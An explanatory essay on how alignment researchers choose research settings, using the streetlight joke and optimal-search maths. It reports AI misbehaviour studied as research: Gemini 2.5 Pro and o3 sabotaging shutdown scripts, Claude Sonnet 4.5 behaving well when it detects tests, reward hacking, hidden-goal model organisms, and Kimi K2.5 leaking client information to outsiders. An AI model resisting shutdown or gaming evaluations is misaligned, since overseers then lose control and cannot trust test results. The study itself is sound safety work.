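# Choosing research settings that resemble future AI systems, and avoiding the streetlight effect

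## What a research setting stands in for, and what the streetlight effect is

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers worry most about future successors to today's language models that could match people at nearly all intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and might conceal their aims from the people testing them. These systems don't exist yet, so researchers experiment on current models and hope the lessons carry over. Every project therefore starts with a choice of what to study in place of the future system.

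One way to choose a research setting badly is to search where it is easiest to look rather than where the thing sought is likely to be. This is called the streetlight effect. Researchers can spend years on a convenient model or a tidy dataset when a more important but more awkward problem needed the effort. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, whose members try to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it, gave advice on where to start in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise anyone doing open-ended research to begin where interesting phenomena are likely to surface and where objective tests of an idea are likely to exist, which at first sounds rather like a recommendation to search under the streetlight.

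Any advice on choosing research settings depends on an assumption about future AI systems. The team expects that, if AGI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will roughly resemble current language models. It concedes that someone who expects something wildly different has less reason to care about its work, and about nearly all other empirical safety work.

### How developers make the models that researchers study

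Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change particular behaviour, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to deliberately give a model a particular trait.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. Sometimes the model scores well through a trick, such as writing code that passes its tests without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. The chain of thought may not reflect all of the model's computation, but people can read it.

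Google DeepMind's team relied on it in a study of models that resist being switched off. The researchers placed Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's own models, at a command-line terminal with a series of mathematics problems, and warned it that a shutdown would come before it had finished them. The script for the shutdown lay within the model's reach. Sometimes the model disabled it, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The chain of thought pointed to a dull explanation: the model had two instructions that it could not both satisfy, and on some runs it put the mathematics first. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time. (Palisade, a separate research group, found that some coding models still resisted occasionally under the same wording.)

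A *setting* is the combination of model, data, environment and behaviour that a project works on. In this example, the setting is Gemini 2.5 Pro at a terminal, with mathematics to finish and a shutdown script it can disable.

### Testbeds, North Stars and proxy tasks

A setting is a *testbed* when researchers use it because they want the results to hold for a system they cannot test yet. Plenty of useful work involves no testbed. For example, an engineer who builds a monitor to catch misuse of a chatbot already on sale is working directly on the system that concerns them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, was both a testbed and a system of concern in its own right, and Google DeepMind's team uses it as its leading example.

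Before releasing Sonnet, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. Sonnet got this result because it had become much better at spotting tests, not because it had become perfectly aligned. When it detected an evaluation, it would choose the most ethical action available. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*, and it may change how the model behaves.

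Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic countered this with a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to change its behaviour. The recipe is short. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after his team's post came out, described it as taking one prompt like "you're in a test" and another like "you are talking to a real user" and comparing the activations. In symbols, the vector is

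*v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real user),

and while the model works through an evaluation the researchers replace its activations *h* with *h* − α*v*, where the number α sets the strength of the push. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of roughly 8%.

That figure is uncertain because the vector may have carried a concept of misbehaviour along with the concept of being tested. If so, the intervention would have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover. The Google DeepMind team raises this possibility itself but doubts that it applies here. The team also asks whether Sonnet was detecting tests or just fictional scenarios.

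Anthropic needed the result for Sonnet itself, as part of an audit before release. Google DeepMind's longer-term goal is to stop far more capable models from acting differently under test. This goal is an example of a *North Star*, the real intermediate goal that a project serves. Since nobody can work on those models, the team pairs the goal with a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models whose result should show progress towards the North Star. Here the proxy task is to suppress one evaluation-aware behaviour in a current model. The result *transfers* if the method that works on Sonnet also works on its distant successors. The approach depends on transfer, which no one can observe in advance.

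Sometimes no current model shows a trait in a form researchers can study, so they build one that does. A *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, is a model deliberately trained or prompted to show a harmful trait so that researchers can study it with a known ground truth. For instance, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then had other researchers who did not know the goal try to uncover it.

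### Why the team changed course

The phrase "robustly useful setting" came from a team that was disappointed with its earlier work. The team had tried for years to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and it spent much of 2024 on one tool for this, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE breaks a model's activations into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. One component found this way seems to be active when the text mentions a person or thing the model has learned facts about.

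The team measured its progress by how closely the components, added back together, reproduced the original activations, and by how few components were active at a time. A researcher can usually improve either measure by giving up some of the other, so an advance meant a better trade-off between them. The team found designs with a better trade-off but could not work out what the improvement was good for. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. Nanda told his audience that he did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

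The team learned more once it tested what people could do with SAEs. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable components would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this mostly proved wrong. SAEs also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge. However, Google DeepMind cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. SAEs were also good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. But where researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate, simpler tools usually worked better. In the Sonnet case, a vector from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as SAEs.

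This history seems to be an example of the streetlight effect. Reconstruction error was easy to compute and improve, and a capable team worked on it for months without being able to say which of their goals it tracked.

By the summer of 2025 Nanda had also lowered his expectations for the wider programme. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. The team took a milder position in the December post. It does not want reverse-engineering to stop and calls it one bet among several, but it thinks the next researcher to join the field will usually do more good with a proxy task on a modern model. The team says it also changed direction because models have become more interesting to study. For example, people had theorised about evaluation-aware behaviour for years, but before 2025 nobody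 had observed it, apart from a few stray remarks by models about odd-looking tests.

Researchers sometimes can't start from a proxy task because they do not yet know what they are looking for. The team then recommends a *robustly useful setting*, which looks worth studying from several points of view and not only under one theory of how the work will help. Such a setting often resembles future systems in some important respect. The team admits that the idea is fuzzy and subjective. Its clearest example is the large set of transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro. Anything the model learned in that training should show up somewhere in them, so they could help researchers discover strange behaviour before it reaches users, find out whether this kind of training produces evaluation awareness, or answer a question that nobody has posed yet. The researchers found some evaluation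 awareness in the transcripts, along with odd displays of frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". They report that reading the transcripts was much more productive once they had at least a tentative North Star in mind.

Few people outside the large AI companies can open such transcripts. Which places are well lit depends a good deal on who is searching.

### The drunk and his keys

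In the usual telling, a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but he is searching under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

Stories related to the streetlight story seem to be older than streetlights. In an undated Persian version, Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room of his house and looks for it in the yard, where there is much more light. John Q (2007), in *Origins of the lamppost joke*, pointed to a Nasreddin telling as an early form of the joke, which people now commonly aim at economists.

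The earliest printed version of the joke that Garson O'Toole knew of when he wrote *Joke* (2013), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, appeared in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924. A policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, looking for a two-dollar bill that he lost on Atlantic Avenue. Nothing suggests that the man has been drinking. A 1932 version from the scouting magazine *Boys' Life*, also reproduced in *Joke*, has no drunk either. In it, a Mr Snoop has lost five dollars in the next block. Evan Esar's 1945 joke dictionary has the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost, but the lost object is a quarter.

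The joke had reached the philosophy of science by 1964, when the philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote of "the principle of the drunkard's search" in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a book on method in the behavioural sciences. He held that it spoiled much of the effort in those sciences. He also criticised the logical positivists who had trained him for analysing sentences such as "all crows are black", which are easy to handle in formal logic but remote from what working scientists do. Teachers still draw the same lesson. *The drunk and the lamppost*, a short version of the joke for researchers, warns against choosing a research area just because the light is better there.

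The linguist Noam Chomsky has told the same joke and drawn nearly the opposite lesson. He says science is a bit like the drunk who looks under the lamppost for a key that he lost across the street: "It has no other choice." Both men think scientists search where the light is, but Kaplan thought his colleagues could have searched elsewhere. Chomsky's remark makes sense if the rest of the street is so dark that a person could crawl over the key without noticing it.

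Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in future models that might reason in strings of numbers instead of words. But it also thinks nobody knows enough about what these models will look like to study the problem productively now. In such cases, it usually advises waiting until models have advanced. The team describes basic science without clear milestones as "fumbling in the dark".

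Alignment researchers also differ from the drunk in that they seldom know where the answer lies. The drunk is certain that he lost the keys in the park, as the man in Copley Square is certain about Atlantic Avenue, and their certainty makes them ridiculous. The researchers' answer could turn up in a present-day model, and searching there takes comparatively little effort. In a comment under the December post, one reader made roughly this point and advised trying the lamp post first, because keys lying there would turn up sooner, though the reader did not claim that they were likelier to be there.

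Starting the search under the lamp is sensible if the keys might be there and the searcher is willing to look elsewhere. If either condition fails, it is the drunk's mistake. Neither is safe to assume in alignment research, where working on convenient problems also brings publications and jobs, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth has used the joke to criticize much of the field.

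## Deciding whether the easy place is worth searching first

Someone who is unsure where they dropped their keys has to decide where to look first and when to move on. Mathematicians solved a simple version of this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, and their solution makes searching under the lamp more reasonable than it seems in the joke.

### The search rule

An object lies in one of several places and stays there. For each place the searcher needs three numbers: the chance *p* that the object is there, the chance *q* that one round of searching finds it if it is there, and the cost *c* of a round. To find the object at the lowest expected cost, the searcher should always look next in the place with the highest value of

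*pq* / *c*.

The product *pq* is the chance that the next round succeeds, so the searcher picks the place with the highest chance of success per unit of effort. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, compared this to "shopping where you expect to get the most per dollar". Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the statistician David Blackwell with the first solution and Black with an independent one. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, also lists Bellman and Kadane among those who arrived at such rules independently.

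After a failed round, the searcher updates every *p* by Bayes' rule. This means multiplying the *p* of the place just searched by 1 − *q*, the chance of overlooking an object that is there, and then scaling all the *p*s up so that they again add to 1. The searcher then applies the search rule to the new numbers to choose the next place.

Somewhat surprisingly, a searcher who only ever thinks one look ahead ends up with the best plan overall. Black proves this with a graph that plots the chance of having found the object so far against the total spent. Each look adds a triangle whose base is the cost of the look and whose height is the chance that the object turns up on that look. Any plan with a finite expected cost has to keep returning to every place, so all such plans contain the same triangles in different orders. The expected cost is the area above the triangles, plus an amount that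 is the same for every plan. Putting the steepest triangles first minimizes that area. Each further look in the same place adds a flatter triangle, so this order never requires a third look there before a second.

### The drunk's second round

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drunk thinks there is a 20% chance that his keys are under the lamp and an 80% chance that they are in the dark. He would almost certainly see them if they were under the lamp, but would probably crawl past them in the dark. A round of searching takes the same effort in either place, so *c* drops out of the comparison.

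| | *p* | *q* | *pq* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: lamp | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| First round: dark | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| After one failure under the lamp: lamp | 0.024 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| After one failure under the lamp: dark | 0.976 | 0.1 | 0.098 |

The drunk should spend his first round searching under the lamp, even though the keys are four times as likely to be somewhere else. If he doesn't find them, the chance that they are under the lamp falls from 0.2 to 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024, and the dark becomes the better place to search by a wide margin. His mistake is to spend the second round under the lamp too. By Black's formula, he should now make fifteen rounds in the dark before returning to the lamp.

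If he follows the rule, he can expect to find his keys in about 9.6 rounds. Searching under the lamp for five rounds before crossing the street raises that to about 12.2, and searching in the dark for fifteen rounds before trying the lamp raises it to about 11.6.

Starting under the lamp is reasonable if *p*, the chance that the keys are there, is at least 0.1, because 0.9*p* is then at least 0.1(1 − *p*). The drunk in the joke is certain that he lost his keys in the park, so his *p* is zero and even his first round of searching is wasted.

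### When the find must also transfer

Keys are keys wherever the drunk finds them. A result about a current model helps with later models only if it transfers, so a research version of the calculation needs another factor:

value = chance of success × chance of transfer × importance.

This example, again with invented numbers, compares two projects that are equally important and take the same effort. The first uses a convenient setting and has a 60% chance of success, but only a 10% chance that a success would transfer. The second uses a harder setting, with a 15% chance of success and a 60% chance of transfer. The convenient project is worth 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the harder one 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, so the harder one is the better choice. The two would be equal if the convenient setting's chance of transfer were 15%. If the harder project took twice as long, its value per unit of effort would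 fall to 0.045, below the convenient project's 0.06.

Nobody can tell a 10% chance of transfer from a 15% one. Google DeepMind's team concedes that working out what will transfer "seems hard" and that much interpretability research does not transfer well. The ratio between two projects' chances may be easier to judge, since a researcher can have an opinion about it without believing either percentage. The convenient project is four times as likely to succeed, so it is the better choice if its chance of transfer is more than a quarter of the other project's.

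The formula also gives one reason to prefer a robustly useful setting. If the convenient project could serve a second, equally important purpose, with a 5% chance of transfer there, its value rises to 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.09, which equals that of the alternative. This only holds if the second purpose is real, and people can easily think of purposes for work they already want to do.

The original rule leaves out importance, and adding it changes the question from where to search next to whether to search a place at all. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, the reward for finding the object depends on where it is, and the searcher may give up at any time. The best plan either searches a place where *pq*/*c* is highest or never searches any such place. A small reward can therefore be a reason never to search a place, but not a reason to search it later. Research teams have far more possible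 projects than they will ever start, so they are mostly deciding which ones to rule out, and they should take importance into account.

### Failures that are hard to read

The rule of searching the easy place first depends on updating after a failed search, so the failure has to be clear. The drunk can see that his keys aren't under the lamp, but research often ends with a partial result, a plausible reason it fell short and an idea for a better version. Google DeepMind's early work on sparse autoencoders followed this pattern for months.

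Without a clear failure, the searcher has no evidence to update on. The lamp's *p* stays at 0.2, its *pq* stays at 0.18, and a searcher who follows the rule faithfully will search under the lamp forever. I think this describes how capable researchers get stuck better than the drunk's stupidity does, and it is why the team attaches proxy tasks and time limits to exploratory work.

Searchers can also read too much into a failed search. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and ships spent 31 days listening for the locator beacons on its flight recorders. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later used this and other failed searches to map where the wreck probably lay. They put the chance of hearing a beacon within range at 0.77, so they multiplied the probability of areas the ships had covered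 by 0.23 before rescaling. Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map assuming that neither had worked. In April 2011, after a week of undersea search, searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that had a high probability on the second map. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal.

A failed search can mean that nothing is there or that the tool doesn't work, and the two call for different next steps. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the drunk has lost his glasses and can't see keys even under the lamp. After one failed round, the chance that the keys are under the lamp is still about 8.5%, over three times the earlier figure. But if he searches there again, he has only about a 1.4% chance of finding them. A sober friend who can see well would have about a 7.6% chance, close to the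 9.2% for a round in the dark. In research, the equivalent of the friend is a different method applied to the same setting.

Alignment researchers also look for more than one thing. *Optimal Sequential Search* (Assaf and Zamir, 1985) showed that Blackwell's rule still holds when the searcher is unsure of the *p*s, if only one object is missing. With several objects and more than two places, the best order can be very different.

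### Tools that light other ground

Easy research often helps with harder research later, because it can produce a tool that makes the harder work easier. This differs from the classical search problem, in which searching under the lamp does nothing to improve the next search in the dark.

Suppose the keys are certainly in the dark, where each round of searching has a 10% chance of finding them, so the drunk expects to need ten rounds. A torch would double that chance and cut the expected search to five rounds. Spending one round looking for a torch under the lamp is then worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above 20%, even though the keys can't be there.

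The *logit lens* is an example of a tool that can be carried from an easy setting to another one. It translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they most strongly predict. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 on GPT-2, which was already easy to study. Six years later, researchers at Google DeepMind used it on a model with a quite different design.

Researchers can claim that almost any convenient project might produce a tool for studying harder problems, so the claim needs some evidence. For example, Google DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as evaluation awareness. The Sonnet case went against that prediction.

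### Waiting for the light to move

The rule treats *q* as fixed, but a setting that is nearly impossible to study this year may be easy to study next year, once a suitable model exists. Suppose a team can run five rounds now, each with a 10% chance of success, or wait and run one round with a 50% chance. The five rounds together have a 41% chance of at least one success, so the team should wait, and it can work on something else in the meantime.

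In December 2025, Google DeepMind's example of a problem to leave for later was detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of text. By June 2026, a model with some of the relevant features was available. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, including Nanda, 2026) studies this Google model, which starts with a block of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions, it passes along vectors that people can't read directly.

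The researchers measured the model's *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of computation that runs without passing through a state people can interpret. If the vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it adapts. To test whether the vectors were readable, the researchers used the logit lens to reduce them to a few likely tokens at each position. The model still did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, and most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text or close to it. If the vectors count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. A monitor reading the two models' outputs did about equally well on both.

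This is good evidence that the easy place to search had moved, but it covers only one design. DiffusionGemma is built in a way that pushes its vectors towards the ones that stand for words, and Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy reinforcement learning, could make later models much more opaque. They also found that the model's final text didn't show all of its work. When asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s, the model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms and only then replaced it.

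Other researchers had already begun studying models that reason in vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work by Ramjee on one such model with a deliberately planted flaw. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the model's answer looked fine. Several groups had also used the logit lens on such models before Engels and colleagues did.

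But early work on systems that are hard to study can also produce false findings, which the classical model of search does not allow for. Some researchers had reported that models reasoning in vectors explore several lines of thought at once, rather like a systematic search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared such models with matched controls and found that reasoning patterns credited to the vector loop also appeared in models without the loop, and even in untrained ones.

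The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a better testbed is likely to arrive soon and current stand-ins are easy to misread. It is weaker if dangerous systems might arrive at the same time as the testbed. In the invented example, the team that waits loses its advantage once the chance of arriving too late reaches about 18%, because 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%, the same as it could have had by starting at once.

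## Choosing a setting

A team that decides to start now instead of waiting still has to choose one setting among hundreds. Google DeepMind's team describes a robustly useful setting in a couple of sentences and then gives examples. It doesn't rank its criteria or score any setting against them, and the idea is fuzzy enough that two careful researchers could produce different lists. But the description and the advice around it contain five criteria, each of which can be turned into a question to answer before the work begins.

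### Five questions to ask

Researchers should choose a setting that resembles future systems in a respect that the behaviour they want to study depends on. General resemblance is less useful. Someone who wants to know how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer, step by step) behave over days of unsupervised work will learn little from a chatbot that answers one question at a time, even the most advanced one on the market.

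The setting should be likely to produce interesting phenomena. Researchers can ask what they might see in the first week that they couldn't already explain. According to the team, the behaviours that earlier models did not show include reward hacking and hints of scheming.

Researchers should choose a setting where useful proxy tasks are likely to exist. They can check this before starting by imagining a finding and asking what it would let them predict. For instance, a team that thinks it knows why a model deceives people should be able to name a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. If researchers can't imagine any finding that would lead to such a prediction, their exploration will be hard to check.

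The setting should look worthwhile under several theories of change, or accounts of how the research would make AI safer. Extra purposes are easy to invent, so a better test is to ask who would still want the results, and for what, if the main reason for the project turned out to be mistaken.

Neglectedness also matters. The team says it is much easier to have a large impact on the interpretability of reasoning models than on sparse autoencoders, because fewer people have worked on it. The search rule supports this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a setting holds something important, and a 50% chance that one project would find it if it is there. The first project has a 15% chance of success. If it fails, the next project's chance is only about 9%. Researchers should therefore ask who has already studied a setting and what they failed to find, though this can be hard to learn because people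 seldom publish failures.

### What the recommended settings offer and lack

Many standard interpretability tools don't work on reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought. The model picks each word partly at random, so researchers can't use calculus, as they normally would, to trace an output back to its causes. In Google DeepMind's simplified account, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin got around this problem by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. At each word, they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a number that is zero when the models assign identical probabilities to the possible next words and grows as they disagree.

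The two models agreed at most words. They disagreed strongly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model also backtracked fairly well. They guessed that the base model had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. They tested this with a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally triggered backtracking, and the hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This explains how a model gets better at mathematics, but it is still some way from explaining why a model put a security flaw into important code, which is the team's example of what research in this setting might eventually explain.

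Deception and reward hacking already occur in models in use, so studying them there is clearly relevant. Researchers can use real cases to design lie detectors or improve audits. But because nobody deliberately trained these models to lie, there are no reliable labels showing which statements are lies, and a false statement might be an honest mistake. The team says it would be reasonable not to study lie detection at all until someone finds better natural examples of deception.

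Model psychology covers whether models have goals, beliefs or intentions. Knowing which goals a model has absorbed would make it much easier to judge whether the model is safe, but asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson had models improve a company's fundraising email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. One model, Kimi K2.5, disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs and gave many reasons at once. The researchers then removed possible reasons from the files. Removing the ethical material cut the rate to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often.

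They also changed who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance to the company's board 88% of the time, to a reporter 29%, to a regulator 23% and to landlords 11%. A model motivated only by ethics would presumably have told the regulator more often. The recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered, which few people would have guessed from the model's explanations.

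Studying what fine-tuning teaches allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can examine the model before and after, along with the data that changed it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and they wanted to stop the model learning the cue without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by blocking the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept. The method can also prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. However, a developer often won't know which cue to block. Many people also now work on emergent misalignment, so a newcomer is likely to have the same idea as someone else.

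The Gemini 3 Pro training transcripts seem to meet nearly every criterion, but the team's work on them was much less productive before it set some tentative goals. One goal was to discover strange behaviours in future models, with the proxy task of finding some in Gemini 3 Pro. The team found the displays of frustration through this task, including one that ended with a figure flipping a table, drawn in punctuation marks.

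The other goal was to learn whether reinforcement learning causes evaluation awareness in general. The proxy task was to look for signs of it in the transcripts. The team calls this a stepping stone because the next question is whether the training rewarded the behaviour, and why. Nobody compared searching with a goal to searching without one, so the claim about productivity rests on the researchers' impression. That impression is believable, because a very large set of transcripts contains thousands of oddities, and a reader without a goal has no way to decide which to follow up.

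The team's list also includes complex decisions in which a model weighs many factors, and teaching AI agents to do interpretability. The concept is loose enough to partly include sparse autoencoders, the team's own cautionary tale. The team calls them "somewhat" a robustly useful setting because many theories of change would benefit from a way to break activations into meaningful parts, but it rejects reducing reconstruction error for its own sake.

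### Why toy models face a higher standard

Google DeepMind leaves three kinds of setting off the list: toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and model organisms that researchers construct. It considers them so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that an investigator can too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. (Other researchers dispute this judgement about model organisms.)

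The team thinks some such projects are great, but wants them to have a convincing North Star and proxy task. A researcher exploring a frontier model can work out the purpose along the way, because almost anything they learn about it might matter, but they can't rely on that with GPT-2 Small.

This standard could have excluded some good work. The logit lens began as one blogger's exploration of GPT-2. The team lists the finding that a model trained to play Othello represents the state of the board among the successes of open-ended discovery. It defends the standard by arguing that research on a model far from future systems mostly contributes methods, since facts about the model are seldom useful in themselves. The logit lens fits this argument well, because later researchers needed the tool and had little use for what it revealed about GPT-2. So a small model can be a good place to develop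 a method, provided someone then tries it on a large one.

### Four earlier bets

Earlier researchers weighed the same considerations differently, and some chose settings less like future systems so that they could grade the results reliably. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) presents nine *gridworlds*, small chessboard-like worlds in which a simple agent moves from square to square. The agent learns from a reward. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers really want, so they always know whether it behaved safely.

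In the off-switch gridworld, the agent can take a short route to its goal past a tile that stops it half the time. It can also take a longer route and step on a button that disables the tile. The designers want it to take the short route and accept the risk. But if the goal is worth *R* and the detour costs *d*, the long route pays better whenever

*R* − *d* > *R*/2,

that is, whenever the detour costs less than half the reward. Of two leading agents of the time, one learned to press the button and the other went straight for the goal. Leike and colleagues did not find the failures surprising, as nobody had designed the agents for this problem.

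Eight years after the gridworlds, Google DeepMind's researchers asked nearly the same question about Gemini. But Gemini's behaviour depended on how it interpreted its instructions, and a gridworld agent has no instructions to interpret. The gridworlds were useful for identifying a problem worth studying, but they gave little evidence about how it would arise in a language model.

Chris Olah made a different bet by starting with networks that recognise images. Critics told him that his approach would fail on models that used language, made plans, learned by reinforcement or were simply much larger. He thought the concern was reasonable, but replied that in 2013 hardly anyone had expected so much progress even on vision models, and that critics might be raising their standards in response to that progress. He also admitted that he was probably driven more by the beauty of the subject than by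 optimism. His first three years or so, he said, included many false starts, such as attempts to visualise very small networks.

His bet has proved partly right. Researchers have since found planning and other unexpected phenomena inside language models, so the programme survived the change in what it studied. But some of the differences his critics named have mattered. Google DeepMind reports that random sampling, long exchanges and outside tools have made models' computations far more complex, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach.

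In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed practising on models that already had more knowledge than some of their supervisors. She argued that GPT-3 had learned enough about illness from its training text to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but that it tended to imitate the strangers. One of her designs, *sandwiching*, uses a model that has more knowledge than laypeople but less than experts. Researchers try to help the laypeople supervise the model as well as the experts would. The experts only check the result of the training. Cotra conceded that this didn't directly address a model that pretends to cooperate, but she expected small cases of such deception to appear before large ones.

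Google DeepMind suggests an exercise similar to Cotra's idea. To imitate the problem of understanding a superhuman AI, researchers may not read a current model's outputs and may only show them to a weaker model. This exercise restricts the researchers, whereas Cotra's design needed a model that was more capable than one group of people and less capable than another.

Joshua Clymer defined a testbed as a problem that is analogous to making AI safe but much easier to grade, much as engineers test rocket parts in a pressure chamber before launch. Developers who want a model to stay honest on questions that no human can answer, for example, could first check whether they can make honesty carry over from questions for ten-year-olds to questions for people with doctorates. Such a test measures the developers' tools, not the safety of a particular model.

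Clymer warned that people could do well on a testbed for the wrong reasons. On one benchmark for detecting hidden triggers in models, some methods scored highly because most of the triggers were simple. The hidden-goal exercise by Marks and colleagues later had a similar problem. A small fraction of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Google DeepMind still rates the work highly but doubts that those solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

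### Checking that the behaviour is what it seems

Researchers can misread a model's behaviour even in a setting that meets all five criteria. Palisade, which built the original shutdown environment, found that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown to continue with its mathematics, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did too. The sabotage looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests that interpretation in a similar environment.

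In each run, Gemini requested mathematics problems one at a time and was supposed to submit all its answers at the end. When it received the third problem, a notice warned that its next request would shut down the machine. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made that request immediately, so trying to save its answers first counted as a failure. This measure was stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

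| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Gemini must allow a shutdown if a notice comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after Gemini submits its answers | 100% |

When Gemini received only the advance warning, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run. Whenever it failed to comply, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its work. The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence against self-preservation as the explanation. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted hardest when it expected replacement, and would have had a reason to resist even after finishing the mathematics.

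The researchers tried their clearer prompt on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and saw no resistance in 500 runs. Rare failures are still possible, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% with no failures in 1,000 runs, and 0.6% with none in 500. The clearer prompt also changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to comply. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore a misunderstanding about procedure.

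Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its environment and found it less effective than its own. The only coding models that still resisted under Google DeepMind's wording were some of OpenAI's Codex models. Google DeepMind speculates that coding models may be inclined to look for puzzles and that a shutdown script resembles one, but outsiders can't examine the models to check.

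Readers of the study disagreed about what it had ruled out. One argued that the AI had behaved exactly as theorists of AI risk predict, because a system with a goal resists a shutdown that would keep it from reaching that goal. Even if an explicit order overrides this reasoning in one case, the reasoning may still be present. One of the researchers replied that this differs from a drive that a model carries from task to task. He thought that if an instruction can reliably override the goal, developers have a workable way to control it. The reader doubted that they could write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. The experiment can't settle this because it tested only whether the AI would obey an order about shutdown.

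Another reader thought the original warning was clear enough, because someone told to take a quiz, and to let go of the pen if anyone comes for it, would not hide the pen. The researchers replied that Gemini seemed to treat the situation more like an escape room, where an announcement that the game is about to end might be part of the game. In 89% of the failures after the advance warning, Gemini considered in its chain of thought that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge.

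Such false alarms have led researchers to put more work into the settings. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that people find alarming behaviour by searching for it, so we don't know how common it is in ordinary use, and that it often has a harmless explanation. *Model Incrimination* offers six environments where researchers can practise telling bad intent from confusion.

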